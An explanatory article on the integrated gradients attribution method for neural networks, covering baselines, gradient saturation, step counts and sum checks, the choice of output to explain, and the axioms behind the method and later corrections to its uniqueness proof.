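# Integrated gradients and what its scores can say about a neural network's inputs and internal representations

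## Attribution, baselines and hidden representations

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It divides an output, such as an image classifier's score for the label "fireboat", among the features of the input, so that each pixel gets a number for its share. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and applied it to image, text and chemistry models. Part of its appeal was that it helped with debugging. For a text model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, the scores showed that the phrase "how many" pushed the model towards a numeric answer, as one would expect, but also that the name "charles" pushed it towards yes or no for no sensible reason. Researchers have since applied the method to units inside networks, where the scores are harder to interpret.

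### Networks, features and gradients

A trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns an output. A classifier usually returns one score per label, but an explanation deals with one of those scores at a time, so the function to explain is an F that turns n features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a single number F(x). In an image, the features are pixel intensities. In text, the network first replaces each word or piece of a word (a token) with a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding. Adding up the attribution scores of those numbers gives a score for the token.

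The network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A hidden representation is the vector of values at some internal location for one particular input. Each entry in the vector is a hidden unit, and its value is the unit's activation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Its network takes three digits i, j and k, and its hidden layer has three units with the values i + j, i + j + k and k. The output layer multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden representation is therefore (3, 6, 3), and the output is 6.

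The gradient of F with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. (Strictly, this rate is a partial derivative, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, and the gradient is the list of all n of them, but people use the word for both.) Standard software computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, so gradients take little compute. In the digit network every input has a gradient of 1, so raising any digit by a hundredth raises the sum by a hundredth. Hidden units have gradients too, and here they are 0, 1 and 0.

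### Why blame needs a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a vector with one number per input feature, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the network's output F(x), relative to a second input x′ called the baseline. They base the comparison on how people assign blame. Someone who blames a burst pipe for a flooded kitchen is comparing the kitchen with one in which the pipe held. The baseline similarly represents the absence of a cause. It is usually an entirely black image for image classifiers and often an all-zero embedding for text.

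Attributions depend on the choice of baseline, as a linear function shows. Take F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 4), where F is 14. Against the baseline (0, 0), x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed 12. Against the baseline (1, 0), where F is 2, x₁ contributed nothing, because it has the same value in the input and the baseline, and x₂ again contributed 12. Both results are correct for the baseline used. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they chose an all-zero image, because the background of those images is zero. Zero means little for DNA sequences, so there they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence.

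### Contribution, information and role

"How important is this part of the network?" can mean how much the part contributes to the output, what information it carries, or what role it plays in the computation. Its role includes what the network computes it from, what the network combines it with, and what it changes in later steps. These questions are easy to confuse, and researchers have different tools for each.

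Attribution methods address contribution. They assign each feature, or each hidden unit, one number for its share in one output.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the hidden representations of an already trained network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that judges the sentiment of a text and a probe that tries to predict parts of speech from one of its layers. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the layer carries that information, but the network may not use it. Huang, in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a Stanford lecture, calls this distinction "encoded vs. used".

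Interventions test what role an internal representation plays in the network's computation. The researcher overwrites an activation partway through the computation, then lets the network compute the rest as usual. The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero, a mean or some other uninformative value. An interchange intervention instead copies in the activation from the same location on a second input.

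On the digit network, with the input (1, 2, 3) and zero as the baseline for each hidden unit, the three tools give these results:

| Hidden unit | Activation | What a probe can read from it | Attribution | Output after ablation to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i + j | 3 | the sum of the first two digits | 0 | 6 |
| i + j + k | 6 | the sum of all three digits | 6 | 0 |
| k | 3 | the last digit | 0 | 6 |

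Geiger and colleagues built this network to show that a probe can score perfectly on a unit that has no effect on the output. Here that unit is the one for i + j, which encodes the sum without error. The same can happen in trained networks. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

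Attribution avoids that mistake, since it measures an effect on the output. The middle unit's score of 6 is correct, but a unit that multiplied the three digits would have received the same score on this input (1 × 2 × 3), so the score alone can't distinguish the two. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged the general limitation at the end of their paper, writing that they had not addressed the interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that input attribution identifies which features matter for a prediction but not necessarily how the model processes them. They recommend it for triage and debugging, but consider it insufficient on its own for explaining the internal computation.

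### Plausible and faithful explanations

Barez and colleagues also warn that attribution methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction, so users need a standard for choosing among them. Looking right is a poor standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will trust reasoning that the model never carried out. Human ratings cannot detect this problem, since people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one.

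For attribution scores, faithfulness more concretely means how well the scores match the observed effects of changing the features they score. Scores can be faithful or plausible without being both. One common test measures how much of an attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object in a photograph. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients also marked pixels on the leaf. The test counts those pixels as errors, but they belong in the explanation if the classifier uses leaves to recognise butterflies. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will be wrong about some inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a Copenhagen doctoral thesis, still uses both terms and adds utility, meaning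 whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

### Where the gradient fails

In a linear model, attribution is easy. With zero as the baseline, each feature contributes its coefficient times its value, and practitioners look at those products all the time. A network has no fixed coefficients, but the gradient at a given input is the natural substitute. On its own it is not enough, because a feature can have a steep gradient and a value of zero, in which case it has added nothing. Hence the usual recipe, gradient times input:

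xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper from Shrikumar's group, identifies this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The product therefore uses an all-zero baseline, even though the user never chose one. The estimate is first-order because it extends the slope at the input in a straight line back to zero, so it is reliable only if the function is linear.

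Networks are mostly not straight, and a common reason is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This is the function that returns its argument when the argument is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Sundararajan and colleagues need only one of them to break the recipe. Their example has a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

When x is below 1, the ReLU returns 1 − x, so f(x) is x and the slope is 1. When x is above 1, the ReLU returns 0, so f(x) is 1 and the slope is 0. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible for the whole increase because it is the only feature. But the gradient at 2 is 0, and multiplying it by the input still gives 0, as Potts shows in his lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*. Both measures therefore attribute none of the increase to x.

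This flattening is called saturation. Past some point, increasing a feature no longer changes the output. Saturation is common in classifiers, which often convert their final score into a probability between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function, a standard way to do this, has a slope of 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.007 at a probability of 0.993. Gradients of the probability therefore tend to shrink where the classifier is most confident, even though people often want confident predictions explained.

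Saturation can also hide a feature's effect when we remove features one at a time instead of using gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output, 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so each ablation shows no effect, although setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. The example also complicates the definition of faithfulness given above, because the "observed effect" of changing a feature here depends on whether the other feature is still in place.

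Gradient times input can also overstate an input's contribution. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 10) outputs zero until x passes 10. At x = 9.9, the output and the product are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient has jumped to 1, so the product is 10.1, about a hundred times the output. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the contributions still add up to the output if −10 is assigned to the unit's bias, but this does little to help someone who wants to know the effect of x.

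In each of these cases the gradient correctly describes the function at one point, but attribution concerns the difference between two points, the baseline and the input. Shrikumar and colleagues responded with DeepLIFT, which replaces derivatives with finite differences between each unit's activation on the input and its activation on the reference input. Integrated gradients keeps the derivatives but adds them up along a path from the baseline to the input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the path from 0 to 2 crosses the stretch below 1, where the slope is 1 and the entire rise takes place.

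## How integrated gradients computes a score

Integrated gradients scores each feature of a network by multiplying the distance the feature moves along a path by the average slope along the way. For example, as x moves from 0 to 2, the slope of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) averages 0.5, so x gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the entire rise in the output.

### The formula

For an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

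IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α marks a position on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The point x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its baseline and input values. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten evenly from black to the original. Because α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral equals the average gradient for feature i along the path.

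The factor in front is the feature's displacement from the baseline. A feature with the same value in both places gets a score of zero, however steep its gradient. A gradient is an amount of output per unit of the feature, so multiplying it by the displacement gives a score in units of output. Scores for an age in years and an income in dollars can therefore be compared. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, derives the factor from a change of variables. The integral adds up gradient times dx, and on a straight line dx equals (x − x′)dα, where x − x′ is constant and can move outside the integral.

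With a baseline of zero, gradient times input differs from integrated gradients only in using the gradient at the input instead of the average gradient along the path. The two methods agree on linear models but can disagree when features interact. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the path consists of the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is the value of x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ scores 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores add up to the output, 6. Gradient times input gives each feature 6, for a total of 12, and so does setting each feature to zero in turn and measuring the drop in output. Integrated gradients splits the 6 evenly because the path changes both features together. If x₁ changed first and x₂ afterwards, x₂ would get all 6.

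### Why the scores add up

The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This is completeness, and the proof takes a few lines. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the network's output at position α on the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Therefore

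Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The corners of a ReLU don't affect the integral as long as the path meets them only at isolated points, because single points add nothing to it.

Completeness lets a reader treat the scores as shares. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of atoms with a bond between them contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%. A negative score means that moving the feature away from its baseline value lowered the output on balance. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, because the scores are then shares of the output itself and a reader can ignore the baseline.

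Completeness only fixes the sum of the scores, though. Giving every feature an equal share of F(x) − F(x′) would also satisfy it, so the case for integrated gradients depends on the other axioms too.

### The procedure

The integral for a trained network rarely has a convenient formula, so programs replace it with an average over a finite number of points:

1. Choose the output to explain and a baseline.
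2. Divide the line between baseline and input into m equal steps and compute a point for each: x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), where k counts the steps.
3. Run the network on each point and take the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every feature.
4. Average the gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's displacement, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′).

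The amount of computation depends on the number of steps, not the number of features, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all features. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, and removing them one at a time would take 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that 20 to 300 calls to the network were usually enough to bring the approximation within 5%. The points do not depend on each other, so a program can process many of them in one batch.

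Interpolation is easy to get wrong. A toy implementation in a course notebook by Potts (2022) adds k/m to the baseline before multiplying by the displacement. That gives the right points if the baseline is zero, but with a baseline of 1 and an input of 3 it puts the halfway point at 3 instead of 2.

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), four equal steps from 0 to 2 begin at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The gradients at these points are 1, 1, 0 and 0. (The function has a corner at 1, so its slope is undefined there, and standard software uses 0.) Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the displacement, 2, gives a score of 1. The check succeeds because f(2) − f(0) is also 1.

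Four steps gave the right score by luck, however. Five steps begin at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, where the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 1.2, which is 20% too high. The formula in the 2017 paper samples the gradient at the end of each step instead. With four steps, this rule gives gradients of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a score of only 0.5, but with a hundred steps it gives 0.98.

### What the sum check can detect

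Exact scores must add up, so any discrepancy in the computed sum comes from the numerical approximation. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), a paper on networks for graph data, proves that the discrepancy equals the error in the numerical integral along the path. A large discrepancy therefore usually means that there are too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum every time and using more steps if it is off. If more steps do not help, the code probably has a bug, such as faulty interpolation or using one output for the gradient and another for the check.

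The number of steps needed varies widely. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the discrepancy for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs that it had labelled correctly. The sum was off by an average of 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 7% with 128, so even 128 steps missed the 5% target. The gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way along the path, where the image became bright enough for the classifier to respond to it, and too few of the evenly spaced points fell there. Choosing the points to suit the classifier reduced the error at 16 steps to 40%, but made almost no difference at 128.

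At the other extreme, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a discrepancy below 1% at eight steps, the smallest number tried, in a test on 1,012 images. It divides the output among paths through the network instead of among pixels, but its sum check is the same. The translation system in the 2017 paper needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues attributed to the network being highly nonlinear. A step count that worked for one network is therefore weak evidence that it will be enough for another.

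A small discrepancy is less informative than a large one, because errors in individual scores can cancel. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂², with input (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The exact scores are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with four steps, using the gradient at the start of each, gives 0.75 and −0.75. Both scores are off by 0.25, but they still add up to 0, the correct total. Swain and Singhi point out that the discrepancy is only a lower bound on the true error.

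*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured how much this matters in trained networks. If a network's only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and similar functions, its output along any straight line consists of straight pieces, and the gradient is constant on each piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur's program finds every piece, multiplies its gradient by its length and adds up the results, which gives the exact scores. They compared these with approximate scores for three classifiers of small colour photographs, using enough steps for the sum to be approximately right.

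| Network | Average error with the sum approximately right | Steps for 5% error, sampling where each step begins | Steps for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Gradients for the exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The step counts are averages that leave out images needing more than 1,000 steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found step counts that were accurate only by luck, like the one above, where 5 samples gave an accurate result but 4 or 6 did not. They therefore counted a result as accurate only if it stayed within 5% for the next few step counts too. Their exact method doesn't extend to most language models, because those models' layers include operations that are not made of straight pieces.

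The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. In the product example, the gradients rise in a straight line, so four trapezoidal steps give both features a score of exactly 3, while using only the gradient at the start of each step gives them 2.25. In ReLU networks the gradients jump, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found the trapezoidal rule less accurate than simpler rules for some images. They still recommend it because it needed 20–40% fewer steps per image on average.

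Software defaults are not always accurate enough. TensorFlow's tutorial uses the trapezoidal rule with 50 steps by default, but it uses 240 for its picture of a fireboat and warns that some cases need thousands. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the implementation that Potts uses, defaults to 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces its points unevenly. Captum returns the discrepancy only on request, so users who keep the defaults won't see it.

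It is safer to rerun the calculation with many more steps and see whether the individual scores change. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) does this for AlexNet, an older image classifier, comparing scores at various step counts with those at 300 steps, and settles on 128 steps. All of these checks test only the arithmetic, and numerically exact scores can still be unhelpful if the baseline was a poor choice.

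### Words and embeddings

The procedure needs features that can change gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. Language models represent each token by an arbitrary identification number, so the point halfway between two of these numbers means nothing. The path therefore runs through embedding space. It starts at the embeddings of a baseline text, or at all-zero vectors, and moves every token's vector in a straight line towards its actual embedding. Most points along the way match no word in the vocabulary, but the network can still process them.

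Each number in each embedding then gets its own score. In his lecture slides, Potts applies the method to a sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, with the sentence "This is illuminating!" as input. The sentence becomes six tokens, including start and end markers, and each token has an embedding of 768 numbers, so there are 4,608 scores. Nobody can interpret the 300th number of an embedding, so Potts adds up the 768 scores for each token. This preserves completeness, because the six totals still sum to the output difference. Adding up the scores of a word's tokens, when it has several, also preserves completeness.

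Other ways of combining scores lose information. Potts prepares his token scores for display by subtracting their mean and dividing by their overall size, so a small positive score can become negative. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), which uses integrated gradients to find the words behind a language model's answers, takes absolute values before adding token scores into word scores. The resulting scores rank words by strength but no longer show whether a word supported the answer or counted against it. TensorFlow's tutorial does the same with a pixel's three colour channels.

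A model that generates text has a separate output for each token it produces, and each output needs its own attribution. For their translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the probability of each German token to the English tokens, and found that "morgen" depended mostly on "morning" and "und" mostly on "and". Their baseline set every token's embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. Because the markers' embeddings were the same in the input and the baseline, their scores were necessarily zero.

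Integrated gradients often takes more steps on language models than on image classifiers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The discrepancy levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but it was more erratic for Qwen, so the paper used 1,000 steps for that model. *XU-RS* (2026) compares prompts with 128 reference inputs instead of one baseline, using 512 points for most references and 2,048 for the other five. The final calculation alone takes 73,216 gradient evaluations.

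### Which output to explain

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, known as a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

F can be either the logit or the probability, and the two can give very different attributions. Suppose the presence of a feature adds 2 to every label's logit. The feature scores 2 if F is a label's logit but 0 if F is the label's probability, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number, leaving the probability unchanged.

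*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this in an attack. It alters an image classifier by adding the same term to every logit, where the term depends on units for a corner of the image. The classifier's probabilities stay the same for every input. Heatmaps of the logits, made with a different gradient-based method called Grad-CAM, are badly distorted, while heatmaps of the probabilities do not change. Integrated gradients has the same weakness, because its scores for the altered logit are its scores for the original logit plus those for the added term.

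Probabilities have a different problem, which is that they saturate. In TensorFlow's fireboat example, the probability of the right label is nearly flat over the last 40% of the path, so the earlier points determine almost the whole score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attribution methods on image models with planted triggers, so the features that matter are known in advance. In these tests, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits than with probabilities. According to the paper, the literature often leaves the choice between the two unclear.

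The right target depends partly on which output the network is meant to produce. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes two views, one in which the logits are the intended output and the probabilities are a convenient way to display them, and another in which the probabilities are the intended output and the logits are an intermediate step. It also reports that in preliminary tests with Grad-CAM and a variant of it, results for the logarithm of the probability mostly looked the same as for the plain probability. When the question is why a classifier preferred one label to another, the difference between their two logits is a good target, because any term common to both cancels and no softmax flattens the result. A report of attribution scores should state its target, since the choice can change the units of the scores, as it does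 between TensorFlow, which explains a probability, and Potts, which explains logits.

The remaining decision is which label to explain. If the classifier is right, the predicted and true labels are the same. If it is wrong, one can explain the predicted label to find out what caused the mistake, or the true label to find out how the classifier treated the evidence for the right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues used the highest-scoring label for their images. Potts used the true labels in a test on artificial data with five features, two of which carried no information about the label. Averaged over the test examples, the three informative features scored between 0.65 and 0.71, and the other two scored −0.02 and −0.01.

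Potts computed scores for a film-review classifier using its predicted labels as the targets. The classifier labeled the sentence "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best" positive, but annotators had marked it neutral. With "positive" as the target and a baseline containing no words, "best" scored 0.43 out of a total of 0.52. If the target were "neutral", the words would get different scores, which would measure how much each word raised or lowered the classifier's output for the label it should have chosen.

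## The axioms and what they single out

Sundararajan and colleagues combined completeness with several other axioms, properties they thought every attribution method should have, and argued that together these lead to integrated gradients. Later authors found errors in both main steps of the argument and repaired it by adding conditions.

### Why axioms instead of tests

One common test takes the pixels with the highest scores, changes their intensities at random and measures how far the classifier's output drops. A large drop is meant to show that the method found the right pixels, but the output may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Tests that use a box drawn around the object can also penalise a correct attribution, as in the butterfly example.

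Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of a test that distinguished whether a bad result came from artefacts of the altered data, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. An axiom avoids this problem because one can prove that a method satisfies it without using any data. They acknowledged that this protects only against faults in the method.

### What the axioms require

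Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom on saturated functions such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Two older image methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also fail. Both send a signal backwards through the network, much as a gradient computation does, but stop it at any ReLU where it is negative. Consider the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with x₁ = 3. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, but both methods give x₂ a score of zero. Methods that fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input can fail too, because the function may be flat throughout that neighbourhood.

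Sensitivity(b), which economists call the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. If F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², for example, then x₂ must get a score of 0 whatever its value.

Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. If a pixel's score is 0.2 for one classifier and 0.6 for another, it must be 0.4 for a model that averages their outputs.

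Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the function's output. The symmetry axiom requires such features to get equal scores when they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. For example, x₁ and x₂ are symmetric in sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), so they must get equal scores if the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that return the same output for every input, such as one that computes 2x and one that computes x + x. Networks often have more parameters than their function needs, so training from different starting points can produce the same function with different parameter values. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it undesirable for scores to depend on which of these values training reached.

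### Why finite differences depend on the implementation

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. So does layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it up at each layer. They compare two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both return 0 when x₁ is below 1, and when x₁ is above 1 the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal, so f and g are the same function. The output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). On the first half of the straight path from baseline to input, the output stays at 0. On the second half, its gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives both networks the same scores, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

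DeepLIFT divides each unit's change in output by its change in input and multiplies these ratios together. In f, the expression inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner expression rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The scores are 2, from ReLU(x₁ − 1), and −1, from x₂.

Gradients don't have this problem because they obey the chain rule, which gives the same overall rate of change however one divides the computation into steps. Finite differences do not generally obey it. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a formula that has only one intermediate quantity, but there the ratios cancel and the rule holds. The rule can fail when several features feed into the same unit. The ratio of 1/2 in f describes a movement that x₁ and x₂ produced together. If x₁ had moved alone, the inner expression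 would have risen from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. A unit's derivative at a given point, by contrast, is the same whichever feature moves it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call implementation invariance "pointless" if it refers to functions rather than algorithms. A method that takes only the function F, an input and a baseline must give every implementation of F the same scores. The axiom can therefore rule out methods like DeepLIFT, but it can't help choose among methods defined on functions. It is also awkward for hidden units, which belong to an implementation rather than to F.

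Even integrated gradients satisfies the axiom only where the gradients exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, which contains the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software will still return scores, but they can depend on how the network computes the maximum. If a ReLU has slope 0 at its corner, as is the usual convention, the scores are 0 and 1 for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and 1 and 0 for ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. These scores violate both implementation invariance and symmetry, although this requires the two inputs to be exactly equal along the path.

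### From shared costs to a straight line

The uniqueness argument comes from economics. Suppose several participants share a project, where participant i demands xᵢ and the total cost is F(x). A cost-sharing method divides F(x) among the participants, just as an attribution method divides an output among features. Aumann and Shapley published one such method in 1974, and integrated gradients is the same calculation applied to a network.

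It belongs to a larger class called path methods, which add up gradients along some path γ from the baseline to the input, straight or not:

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

Here γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes at position α. On a straight path this rate is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives the formula for integrated gradients.

Lerma and Lucas show how the choice of path affects the scores for F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). In a unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The areas always add up to 1, as completeness requires, but their sizes depend on the path.

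The argument in the 2017 paper then has two steps:

1. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. For this the paper relies on a theorem about cost sharing by Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*.
2. The straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, so integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies all the axioms.

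The drawing explains most of the second step. The diagonal divides the square equally, while a path that bulges to one side gives x₁ and x₂ different scores. An S-shaped path could still enclose equal areas, so the proof uses a function that rises only along one of its bulges. For that function, the feature that lags behind gets the larger score. (Lerma and Lucas noticed that the original proof defines this function inconsistently, with two different values in one region, and they supplied a version that works.)

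### Detours and averages

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, showed that the first step is false as stated. Friedman's theorem covers only costs that start at zero, vary smoothly and never fall when someone demands more, and only methods that never assign a negative share of the cost. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so negative scores have to be allowed, which admits methods that the theorem excludes.

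Their counterexample again uses F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, now with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 0) as the input. The direct path between them gives both features a score of 0. A detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives scores of 1 and −1, because x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 on the middle leg and x₂ lowers it back to 0 on the last. The detour method satisfies all four axioms in the first step, but it is not one of the path methods in Friedman's theorem, which are monotone, meaning that no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value.

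The 2017 paper's claim that completeness implies sensitivity(a) also fails for some paths with detours. An example is F(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂) on the same detour. Only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input, and the output rises from 0 to 1. But the whole rise happens on the last leg, where only x₂ changes, so x₂ gets a score of 1 and x₁ gets 0. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the implication holds for monotone paths, including the straight one.

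Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The detour with scores of 1 and −1 breaks this rule. Completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) do lead to monotone path methods once this axiom is added. The proof adds to F a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the added function's scores. The result extends to networks with ReLUs as long as the parts of the paths that lie on the corners have zero length. They left open whether the original four axioms alone guarantee that a method is at least some combination of path methods.

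Even the repaired theorem allows averages of several paths. Janzing and colleagues had already stated the result for weighted averages of path methods, and a working paper by Friedman describes these as convex combinations, possibly infinite. This matters for the second step, because an average of crooked paths can preserve symmetry. For the function x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the bottom edge of the unit square and then up gives x₂ the whole output, while going up first and then along the top edge gives it all to x₁. The average of the two paths' scores gives each feature one half. Symmetry can therefore single out the straight line only if the method is already restricted to a single path.

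### Four sets of conditions that work

Even among methods that use a single path, symmetry does not quite single out the straight line. It applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so a path may bend in every other case. Lerma and Lucas construct a path whose bend depends on how far apart the features' values are. It is straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but from (0, 0) to (2, 1) it passes through the points (t + t², t²). For F = x₁x₂, this second path gives scores of 5/6 and 7/6, where integrated gradients gives 1 and 1. They call the example artificial and see no reason for it to rule out straight lines. But the gap matters beyond this example, since *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which adapts its path to reduce noise, also includes a proof that its path preserves symmetry.

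Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of conditions that do single it out:

| Distinctive condition | Required along with it | Integrated gradients is the only one among |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | a single monotone path | monotone path methods |
| Proportionality | linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | all baseline methods |
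| Symmetric monotonicity | linearity, completeness, sensitivity(b), and non-decreasing positivity if the network has ReLUs | all baseline methods |
| Division of products by exponent | scores that converge when polynomials approximate the function | all baseline methods, for smooth functions |

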